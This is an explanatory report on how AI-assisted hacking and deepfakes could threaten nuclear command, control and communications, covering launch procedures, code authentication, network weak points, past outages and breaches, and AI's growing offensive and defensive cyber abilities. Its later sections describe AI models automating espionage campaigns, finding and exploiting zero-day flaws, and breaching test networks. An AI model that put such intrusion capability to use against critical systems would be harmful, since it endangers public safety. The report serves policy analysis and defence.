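# AI-assisted cyber intrusion and deepfake deception against nuclear command and control

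## How nuclear warnings, decisions and orders travel

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and directs its nuclear forces. All nine nuclear-armed states need one, because a missile cannot deter an attack if leaders have no way to get an order to its crew. An adversary might try to read the system's traffic, block an order, or put false information in front of a leader who has minutes to act. AI can help people find and exploit flaws in computer networks, and it can produce deepfakes, which are audio, video or imagery that falsely show a person saying or doing something, or an event taking place. How much harm either could do depends on how warnings and orders travel, and on what the people along the route check before passing them on.

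Outsiders can follow that route step by step only for the United States, and even then with gaps. Officials have long feared that an adversary who knew the launch procedure well could disrupt it, as The President and the Bomb's *Nuclear launch process* explains, so they guard the details closely. Public information comes mainly from Pentagon handbooks, congressional researchers, retired officials and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying the system.

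For the other eight states (Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), published accounts seldom cover much more than who holds authority and roughly what equipment they have. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Russia's system as a vast Cold War network under a single decision-maker, much like the American one, and China's as simpler and free of old hardware. In India, a political council under the prime minister holds authority, supported by an executive council. Pakistan's prime minister heads its National Command Authority, while a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, manages nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises concern that a single failure could disable the whole system. Conclusions from the American case may not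 apply to any of these eight states.

The U.S. Department of Defense's handbook chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) define in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and enemy forces. Planning produces and updates the options for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the review and consultation before an order, and force direction carries out the decision, including a decision to stop. Force management means assigning, training and maintaining the forces so that they are ready when an order comes. These functions rely on about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's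 *Defense Primer* (2025). The systems include warning satellites and radars, fixed and airborne command posts, and communication links ranging from ordinary telephone lines to hardened satellites. Conventional forces also use many of them. The Pentagon is replacing much of the older equipment, which could introduce new flaws.

### From sensor to launch crew

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for the most hurried case, a Russian missile attack on the United States. The timeline is one expert's reconstruction rather than an official schedule.

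Within a minute of a missile launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. Ground stations process the data and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian warning organisation; to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By minute four, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever senior advisers they can reach. The head of STRATCOM then has about a minute to describe the threat, lay out the options and their likely casualties, and recommend one.

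American practice calls for confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, because whatever fools one kind of sensor is unlikely to fool the other. The official term, according to the Congressional Research Service, is "dual phenomenology". Yet in Blair's timeline the ground radars pick up the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen, after the president has heard the options. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the ground systems had provided any information.

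The president has until about minute seventeen to decide. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase (the "football") with secure communications and a book of prepared strike options. The president may choose one of these, ask for something different if time allows, or wait. Advisers may argue, but nobody else has to agree. Once the president chooses and proves his identity, the Pentagon command centre turns the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a coded text of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The centre sends it directly to missile, submarine and bomber crews.

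The crews check the message in roughly two minutes. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) begin to leave their silos at about minute 22, a few minutes before the first Russian warheads land. Submarines start firing at about minute 35. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile once it has launched.

Missiles from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. A president could have much longer to think if the war grew out of a regional conflict. The Congressional Research Service notes in its account of launch authority that a president could also gain time by deciding to absorb the attack and respond afterwards.

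### What the codes check, and what people must judge

The president carries a card, which officials call the "biscuit", with a code that he uses to prove his identity when giving a nuclear order. The code does not fire the missiles, although popular accounts of "the nuclear codes" suggest that it does. A machine at the National Security Agency generates a new code each day, and the president reads it out when the command centre asks him to authenticate himself. A match is accepted as proof that the order comes from the president and not from an impostor. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives the example of a Russian hacker.

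Launch crews also authenticate orders by code. An order reaches them as a string of characters, and they compare its codes with those on a sealed card kept in a locked safe. They never see or hear the president, so they accept or reject the order based on the codes and the procedure. The officers in the Pentagon do hear a voice, but a familiar voice without the right code should not be enough. According to published accounts, even a flawless forged video of a president ordering an attack would not cause a launch unless the forger also had the codes and access to the proper channels.

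This kind of authentication checks who sent an order and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the president had sound reasons for giving it. An order to retaliate based on a false report would still pass. The steps that shape the president's beliefs depend much more on human judgement and trust.

Early in the process, warning officers hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to confirm what their displays show. The U.S. Department of Defense says the final assessment combines sensor data with the NORAD commander's own judgement of its validity. Blair writes that a STRATCOM commander who has a good personal relationship with the president might call the president directly, even on a cell phone. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, formerly of the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that the process is more formal and that the Pentagon centre contacts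 the White House Military Office, which connects the president to a secure channel. If Blair is right that a commander might call directly, a president could have to rely on recognising the caller's voice when first told of an attack.

The conference that follows also relies on trust. Blair's timeline contains a code challenge for the president but none for the advisers who speak to him. Secure lines and the staff who connect them offer protection against an impostor, and several people on one call can correct each other, but the president still has to trust that the people on the line are who they seem to be and that their information is good.

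Officers at the command centre can also exercise limited judgement. Kehler said that if a president called without warning to order a strike, he would first ask his own operations centre what was going on. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The defence secretary has no veto and, by Blair's account in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, does not confirm the order. Further down the chain of command, missile crews in underground bunkers have almost no context, and they presume that an order with valid codes is lawful and that their superiors have done their jobs.

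### Always and never

Any nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the leader orders their use and never work otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) uses the official terms for these requirements, positive control for "always" and negative control for "never". Measures that strengthen one often weaken the other.

Most American nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with the right code. They stop a rogue crew or a thief from using the weapon, and their designers meant them to slow the process so that people could make a final check. But a lock also stops a loyal crew if the message with the code fails to arrive. Blair, who served in the Minuteman missile force, claimed that before 1977 its crews had to set an unlock panel to eight zeros before they could fire, and that they all knew the number. If he was right, a lost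 code could not have prevented an authorised launch, but the lock did not restrain the crews either. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever enabled or launched a Minuteman, and Blair (2015) published a rebuttal.

The president's biscuit, the card of codes he uses to prove his identity, has the same weakness. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. While the card was missing, the check meant to stop impostors would also have blocked the real president, unless officials had another way to identify him.

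Other arrangements favour "always". Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and the missiles will fire if two of the five crews turn their keys. An enemy therefore cannot block a launch by killing a few crews, but the missiles would also fire if three crews refused the order. STRATCOM retransmits launch orders after the Pentagon has sent them, so that they get through even if some links fail. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent a practice order as a real one.

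Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling the captains of the country's missile submarines what to do if all communications are lost. The letters make it harder for an enemy to escape retaliation by destroying the government in London. But they also leave a captain to decide what a long silence means, a judgment that no code can help with. Predelegation, the practice of giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, involves a similar trade-off.

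### Retaliation, stability and the routes to nuclear use

A second strike is a state's nuclear retaliation after an enemy has attacked it. If both sides are sure they could retaliate, neither has much to gain from rushing to strike. This confidence is the main support for crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Submarines contribute most to this stability because they are hard to find, whereas silos are at known locations. Besides surviving weapons, retaliation requires a surviving person with the authority to order it and a working link to the crews, so an attack on NC3 can threaten a second strike without damaging any missiles.

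Launch under attack is a way around that vulnerability. It means firing after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands, as in Blair's timeline. Sources use the term differently. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, calls this launch on warning, while Hays reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. The Institute for Defense Analyses says one reason to be able to act promptly is to use nuclear forces before an enemy destroys them or disables their command system.

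Critics of the option point to false warnings the United States received during the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it within the half hour. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. That reply is more convincing for ordinary malfunctions than for deliberate deception, because a competent deceiver would try to make the data look unambiguous.

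Nuclear weapons could be used deliberately, inadvertently or by accident. Use is deliberate when a state's leaders intend it, as when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Inadvertent use results from deliberate conventional or cyber actions whose nuclear consequences nobody intended. It has never happened, but it plausibly could if a state disabled an enemy satellite to win a conventional battle. If the satellite also gave warning of nuclear attack, its owner might conclude that such an attack was coming and launch nuclear weapons.

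Accidental use starts with a technical fault or a human mistake. In 1979 a training tape set off a false warning at NORAD of a Soviet attack. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat but, as Hays notes, did not escalate it to a missile attack conference, where commanders coordinate a response. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The military had detected nothing, but the agency took 38 minutes to correct the warning by text message.

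The three routes are harder to tell apart when someone plants the false warning. If an intruder in a warning network meant only to embarrass or distract its operators, and a launch followed, the use would be inadvertent. If a third party planted the warning to make two other states fight, the case would not fit neatly into any one route, because the third party would have intended the war, while the leader who gave the order would have acted on purpose but been wrong about the facts.

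## What a cyber intrusion into nuclear command could do

Someone who broke into a nuclear command network could read the data it carries, stop that data from getting through, or plant a false warning. Computer security specialists sort such harms by what the owner loses, and Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM*, applies their terms to American land-based missiles. Espionage takes away confidentiality. Denial takes away availability, so the system does not work when its users need it. Falsification takes away integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed the data. The three harms differ greatly in what the victim would notice and what its leaders would conclude.

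### Reading, blocking and altering

A government will usually not notice a spy reading its network, because messages still arrive on time and screens look normal. The spy may learn where mobile missiles are hidden or which communication links a commander depends on. This knowledge can make a first strike look feasible, and so contribute to the deliberate use of nuclear weapons. It can also calm a crisis if it convinces a nervous government that its rival is not preparing to attack.

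An intrusion becomes more dangerous if the victim discovers it. Access that lets an intruder read a system may also let them damage it, and Borja describes the theft of data on missile operations as the first step in a sophisticated attack. A government that finds foreign software in its warning network during a crisis cannot easily tell whether the other side wanted information or was preparing to disable the network. If it assumes the worst and launches, an intrusion meant only for spying will have led to inadvertent nuclear use.

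Denial is obvious at once, because a line goes dead or a missile stops reporting its status, but its cause may not be. Officers might suspect a broken part, a conventional attack that happened to hit a shared cable, or the opening move of a nuclear war. An attacker confident of having cut a rival's leaders off from their weapons might strike first. In the worst case described in the Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, a state disables a rival's weapons and uses its temporary monopoly to coerce that rival. The victim might fire while it still could, or give field commanders advance authority to launch, which makes an accident more likely.

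American planners worried about being denied communications long before they worried about hackers. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, recalls that many Cold War exercises began with Soviet nuclear strikes on Washington and on the country's power and telephone networks, which would have left the United States able to retaliate only in a disorganized way. By the 1980s communications were clearly more vulnerable than the weapons, and the government spent heavily to protect them and to settle who would take command if leaders died.

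Communications broke down on 11 September 2001 even though the hijackers had not targeted them. NORAD asked three times for someone from the civil aviation authority to join the Pentagon's emergency conference. The official who joined, fourteen minutes after the first request, knew nothing about emergency procedures. Bracken adds that Vladimir Putin asked for reassurance about the raised American alert level, and that the White House could not reach the president for an answer.

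Successful falsification leaves the victim with false information that looks sound. An intruder might show warning officers no sign of an attack while real missiles were on their way, which would help an enemy who had already decided to strike. Or the intruder might show them an attack that was not happening and provoke a launch. A faulty computer caused a similar false alarm on 3 June 1980, when a screen at a Strategic Air Command post showed Soviet missiles approaching. Commanders told bomber pilots to start their engines, and crews prepared ICBMs for launch, before officers realised that something was wrong.

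To produce a more convincing false warning than that fault did, an intruder would have to make the same false attack appear on sensors that work on different principles, or corrupt the data where the streams merge. Even if officers caught the false report, they would have to question all the others, and might stop believing a true warning.

### Hubs, links and redundancy

Whether an intruder could do any of this on a scale that matters depends partly on how the parts of a system connect. Schneider (2026), who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that scholars have overlooked these connections, and that this may explain why they disagree. Pessimists reason from nuclear theory that hidden threats to command would push states towards using their weapons. Optimists point out that cyber operations have seldom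 made a crisis more violent. Schneider thinks which side is right depends on how the network is structured.

In her analysis, a node can be a satellite, radar, command post or submarine, a link is a channel between two nodes, and a hub is a node with many links. She borrows from percolation theory, which studies how many nodes or links a network can lose before it breaks into disconnected parts. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them can lose many nodes and degrade gradually, while one built around a few hubs may collapse after losing one or two. But hubs make a network faster and easier to control, and a state may reasonably want tight control over its nuclear weapons even if that makes them easier to cut off.

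Schneider cites the internet as a network that survives the random loss of a great many nodes. An attacker, however, does not choose targets at random. Physicists who study networks have found that the internet withstands random failures well but would break apart much sooner if someone removed its best-connected hubs.

Redundancy also protects less than it seems to if the backups share a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one in five chance of cutting any one link to a missile base. With four independent links, the chance of cutting them all is one in 625, but if all four contain the same faulty chip, it could be close to one in five.

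The other feature Schneider analyzes is entanglement, the sharing of systems by nuclear and conventional forces. She combines it with the number and size of the nodes to get four types of network, and assigns an outcome to each.

| | A few large hubs, limited routes | Many small nodes, multiple routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional systems entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
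| **Nuclear and conventional systems separate** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Her reasoning depends on how certain an attacker can be of an intrusion's effects. If a rival's nuclear network has a few hubs and serves no other purpose, the attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect the damage to spread and last, which makes a first strike more tempting. If the same hubs also serve conventional forces, an attacker may target them to win a conventional battle, which could leave the victim fearing for its nuclear weapons. Splitting the hubs into many small shared nodes makes each one a less valuable target, but it also makes the network so complicated that neither side can predict what an intrusion will do.

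Schneider then applies the scheme to sensors, weapons and command links. During the Cold War, warning of a missile launch depended on a few satellites that did little else. Losing them would have been disastrous, but nobody would have mistaken them for conventional targets. Today many more sensors contribute, and an attacker would need separate exploits for several kinds of sensor to affect the warning much. Software can also compare the sensors' readings and discard one that doesn't match the rest.

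However, the data come together in a small number of processing centres that also serve conventional forces. An attack on a centre's power or cooling would probably disrupt it only briefly, because centres have backups, so it would mainly suit someone about to strike. Cutting the links into and out of a centre would be very difficult. Schneider worries most about someone altering the data inside.

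The United States and Russia have fewer bombers, submarines and missiles than they did in the Cold War, so each one matters more. Some countries also have fewer types. Schneider lists submarines and aircraft for both Britain and France, but Britain retired its air-delivered bombs in 1998 and now relies on submarines alone. An attacker would normally need a different exploit for each type of weapon. A flaw in a chip or navigation system that many weapons share would be far more dangerous, because a state that knew of it might expect to strike first without facing retaliation. But planting one would take years of work inside the supply chain. Schneider thinks it more likely that systems would start to fail on an aircraft or submarine already on alert, and that its crew would have to decide whether the errors meant an attack was coming.

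Command posts are few and have few links, most of which carry orders in one direction. They are therefore the most damaging nodes to lose and, by one assessment, the hardest to reach. The channels that connect them to the forces vary in security. An attacker has to be within range to interfere with a radio relay. Satellite links are easier to disrupt because their ground stations often stay in one place. Cables on home territory are the most secure, but a commander can use them only from a fixed site.

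Schneider concludes that the most dangerous attacks exploit people's trust in data, because their effects can spread through a whole system and they are more likely to succeed than attacks that destroy equipment. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, she described watching a display for signs of a North Korean invasion as a young lieutenant in South Korea. When something appeared to be heading south, an experienced colleague would explain that certain sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day, so she could ignore that one track and believe the rest. She thinks that with today's mass of sensors and software, she would have to believe everything or nothing.

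Her own evidence complicates this conclusion. In wargames she ran, players became more hesitant when they were uncertain about cyber operations and more confident when they had cyber exploits of their own. She said in the interview that she had come to see deliberate escalation as the more likely path to war. If she is right, an intrusion that spreads doubt may be less dangerous than one that creates false certainty, for example by showing a convincing picture of incoming missiles. She also classes most nuclear use that results from corrupted data as accidental, although a leader who fired because of a forged warning would have done so deliberately.

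The four cells of the table are hypotheses. No known cyberattack has led to the use of nuclear weapons, so Schneider had no cases to count, and she does not estimate how much higher the "highest chance" is. Countries can also be hard to place in the table. The American system fits several cells at once because it has dispersed sensors, centralised data processing and very few command posts.

The link between hubs and deliberate attack also depends on what happens after a hub fails. Arrangements such as Britain's letters of last resort weaken that link. Researchers could test parts of the scheme by running the same simulated crisis on networks with different shapes.

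### What the public record shows

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into NORAD's computer from his bedroom. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June that year, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reports that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a break-in could really happen, and that Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

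Fifteen months after his question, Reagan signed a directive titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984). It warned that government systems were highly susceptible to interception and "unauthorized electronic access", and it made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for assessing how vulnerable they were. The published text, which has a passage deleted, covers government computers and telecommunications in general and does not mention nuclear command. The episode is good evidence that a president and his top general took intrusion seriously, but it does not indicate that an outsider could have launched a missile.

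In the best-documented loss of contact with nuclear weapons, on 23 October 2010, a squadron's five launch control centres at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with all 50 of their Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The missiles made up one-ninth of the American ICBM force. Personnel had received error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, 2010). Security forces surveyed every silo with cameras, and physical inspections took several hours (Cronk, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, 2010).

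The cause was a badly seated circuit card, which made one control centre transmit out of turn and jam the line that all five shared. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the effect to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Investigators had traced similar trouble to a loose card in 1998, but the Air Force had never carried out some of their recommendations. Borja writes that it spent more than $10 million on fixes in 2011.

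Officials said that an airborne control centre could have fired the missiles if necessary. Blair, in a 2017 article reprinted by Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, stressed that the underground crews could neither have fired them nor told whether an enemy was trying to. Both accounts can be true, because the aircraft provided a separate way to launch the missiles. Borja adds that the crews temporarily lost some of their ability to stop an unauthorised command, although an intruder would still have had to produce one that the missiles accepted.

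The outage shows what denial looks like to the people on duty. They could not at first rule out an intruder, they sent people to look, and they became less concerned once they found a technical cause. They had time to do this because the country was not on high alert. No attacker caused the outage, so it is no evidence either way on whether outsiders can get into launch systems.

Barack Obama ordered a wider review of the land-based missiles, and its conclusions were still classified when Borja wrote. Officials involved in the review told Blair that it had found a flaw that could have let hackers shut down Minuteman guidance systems, disabling the missiles for days or weeks. Military officials also told Blair that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon had found a weakness that could have given outsiders control of a Navy transmitter in Maine, which sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic.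 The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would confirm any unexpected order through a second source.

Blair did not name these officials, so outsiders cannot check what they told him. Even if they were right, the flaw in the missiles would have prevented a launch rather than caused one, and someone who controlled the transmitter would still have needed valid codes.

Official reviews since then have raised concerns but given few specifics. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, set up a task force that took more than 50 briefings over 18 months. Its report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), concluded that the country "cannot be confident" its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent. Pentagon test teams had easily disrupted or defeated American forces in exercises using tools available on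 the internet. The task force wanted STRATCOM to ensure that nuclear forces and their communications could survive such an attack. Its conclusion was about military computing in general, not about a demonstrated way into launch systems.

In 2017 another task force of the Defense Science Board warned that even the perception that American strike forces were vulnerable was "dangerous and destabilizing". It also called for a programme to certify the cyber security of nuclear forces and NC3. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that testers had taken control of some new weapon systems with fairly simple tools and had gone largely undetected, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. The GAO confirmed that its study included nuclear systems but did not name the systems that testers got into, so the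 public cannot tell whether any of those were nuclear.

Secrecy still limits what outsiders can learn. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which deals with command after a nuclear attack, is classified in full. In January 2026 the same office announced an *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* to assess how well the Pentagon was reducing risks to its "high-risk" NC3 systems.

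Outside experts have had to rely on scenarios. A study group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, analysed four in 2017. Its 2018 report concluded that cyber threats raise the risk of unauthorised nuclear use and of use through false warnings or miscalculation, and could undermine confidence in the deterrent. Beyza Unal, who co-wrote Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons* the same year, told Government Executive (2018) that a compromised American warning system might miss an attack or pass on unreliable information.

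The magazine went further and argued that North Korea could ruin the deterrent just by making a credible threat to hack it. This claim seems too strong. An attacker who claimed to have disabled a rival's missiles would be risking its survival if the claim were wrong, and even a modest chance of retaliation may deter it.

Intruders have entered networks near the nuclear enterprise. In 2008 a computer worm reached the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks, probably because an authorised user plugged in an infected USB drive. The 2013 task force reported "staggering losses" of weapon design information from the Pentagon and its contractors.

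The Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains American nuclear warheads, disclosed in December 2020 that the SolarWinds espionage campaign had reached it. The department said the malware was confined to business networks. In July 2025 it said attackers exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software had affected a very small number of its systems, including some at the NNSA. These breaches show that spies can get into the computer networks of offices that handle nuclear work. But the NNSA does not send launch orders, and no public account of either breach describes an intruder reaching a system that does.

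### Isolation, old hardware and new parts

Command nodes are probably very hard targets. Many military systems are not connected to the internet. Launch orders can travel over several telephone, satellite and radio networks, and any of a squadron's five control centres can take over missiles from another. Crews do not hold all the codes they need for a launch, and the president's authorisation code reportedly exists only in physical form, so an intruder could not copy it from a computer. Generals have also argued that the age of the equipment, some of which still used eight-inch floppy disks in 2016, protects it.

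Isolation is the strongest of these protections, but it is not complete, because people still have to maintain an isolated network and bring new data into it. The 2008 worm crossed onto classified networks that were supposed to be separate. Stuxnet, malicious software that Israel and the United States allegedly developed, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose computers were also isolated.

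Warning systems are harder to isolate than launch controls because they must take in information from outside. Borja cites ground controllers who said American infrared satellites register about 8,000 events a year, of which only about 200 are missile launches. Software helps work out where an object came from and where it will land. According to documents released in 2016, testers had found cybersecurity problems in this system, and nobody had completed a full vulnerability assessment. An intruder would therefore probably find it easier to influence what a president believes than to forge a launch order.

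Age is a much weaker defence. Criminals distributed ransomware on floppy disks in 1989, and old equipment is usually updated over time. Davis told the Senate on behalf of Air Force Global Strike Command that the Minuteman III has been on alert for 55 years. Technicians have repaired and updated it throughout that period. When Pentagon testers examined other systems that people had thought too old to hack, they found later upgrades that could give an attacker a way in.

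The Pentagon is replacing its nuclear missiles, bombers and command network, according to Air Force testimony to Congress (Gebara, 2026). New equipment can fail in new ways. When the Air Force tested terminals meant to carry nuclear messages by satellite in 2015, some emergency messages arrived corrupted or not at all, although nobody had attacked the terminals. Modern systems also contain more commercial parts, which need frequent security updates, but planners usually schedule maintenance on a nuclear missile weeks or months ahead. Known flaws may therefore remain unfixed longer than they would in an office computer.

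Supply chains are also a risk, because a manufacturer or supplier could hide a flaw in a part before it reached an isolated network. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Air Force had not followed some of its own safeguards when buying parts for the warning satellites and the new terminals. The New Statesman reports that a Pentagon investigation in 2014 found Chinese-made components in American military aircraft and missiles. This shows how hard it is to control where parts come from, though it is not evidence of sabotage.

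Still, replacement gives engineers their best chance to build security in. Borja cites a survey of software for aircraft and other safety-critical systems, which found that most errors arose at the design stage and cost more to fix the later they were noticed. AI tools that find flaws quickly could help designers at that stage, but they could also help attackers. The 2017 task force recommended that new nuclear systems "should not be networked by default", because each connection gives an adversary another possible way in. The NNSA faces the same choice with the weapons themselves. According to Homeland Security Today's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, its officials told the GAO that current warheads contain little vulnerable computing because they are so old, but that those entering service after 2030 may contain more.

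## What AI adds to cyber attack and cyber defence

To attack a military network, intruders have to learn what equipment and software it uses, find a flaw, write an exploit that turns the flaw into access, move through the network to the machine that matters, and produce the effect they want at the right moment. AI now does much of the scouting, flaw-finding and exploit-writing faster and more cheaply than people can, and it can make many attempts at once.

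AI changes other parts of an attack much less. It helps least against isolation and secrecy, which nuclear command relies on heavily. An AI model cannot carry an infected drive into a guarded building or bring a transmitter within range of a radio relay. It cannot read a design that exists only on classified paper, although it could help a spy search through stolen documents. It also cannot guarantee that an exploit will work months later on a machine the attacker has never been able to test.

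### Attacks and tests in late 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first public account of espionage run largely by AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government but breached only a small number, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025). The percentage describes how much labour the attackers saved and does not mean that they got into anything a skilled human team could not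 have reached.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had in a few weeks found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers). They included critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also exploit such flaws when a user told it to. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic published details of only a small sample.

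Anthropic's researchers worried more about AI writing exploits than about it finding flaws. A flaw is of little use to an attacker who cannot turn it into access, and doing so used to take scarce expertise. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. This ability was a main reason Anthropic held the model back from general release.

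The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models beat that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the tasks would become nearly three times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second.

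These estimates are rough because only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt, which makes the models look weaker than they are. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length.

AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range named Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computing.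 GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

The range was easier to attack than a guarded military network. Its machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. The testers had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. However, the models could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human expert steering them.

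Criminals and spies are already using AI in real attacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that attackers were pairing automated tools designed for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without them, the tools were faster, searched more exhaustively and learned instantly from failure. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and they were noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

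Three weeks earlier the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not, at that point, seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being found. Both statements could be true if attackers have switched to AI for break-ins they would once have done by hand and most newly found flaws have gone unused.

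In November, the FBI issued an alert about one of these tools, Artex. Attackers had used it since at least August against many sectors, including defence. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to the text reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). A second FBI warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), covers AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. (A presidential order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the federal agency that protects civilian networks had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither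 agency described an intrusion into nuclear command.

### Finding flaws first, and fixing them safely

Defenders can use the same abilities, and they start with some advantages. They can read their own source code, they do not have to hide while they search, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software early. In October 2026, Linux developers patched more than a thousand flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

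Defenders can also try to rule out whole classes of flaw through formal verification. An ordinary test checks only some inputs, whereas formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input within stated limits. These proofs take people a great deal of work to write. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI models might do some of this work by drafting proofs for a computer program to check.

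A proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It covers only the property its author wrote down, and it would not stop an intruder who had stolen a password or hidden a flaw in a chip. Still, engineers could prove important properties of the code in the Pentagon's new command systems before it goes into service.

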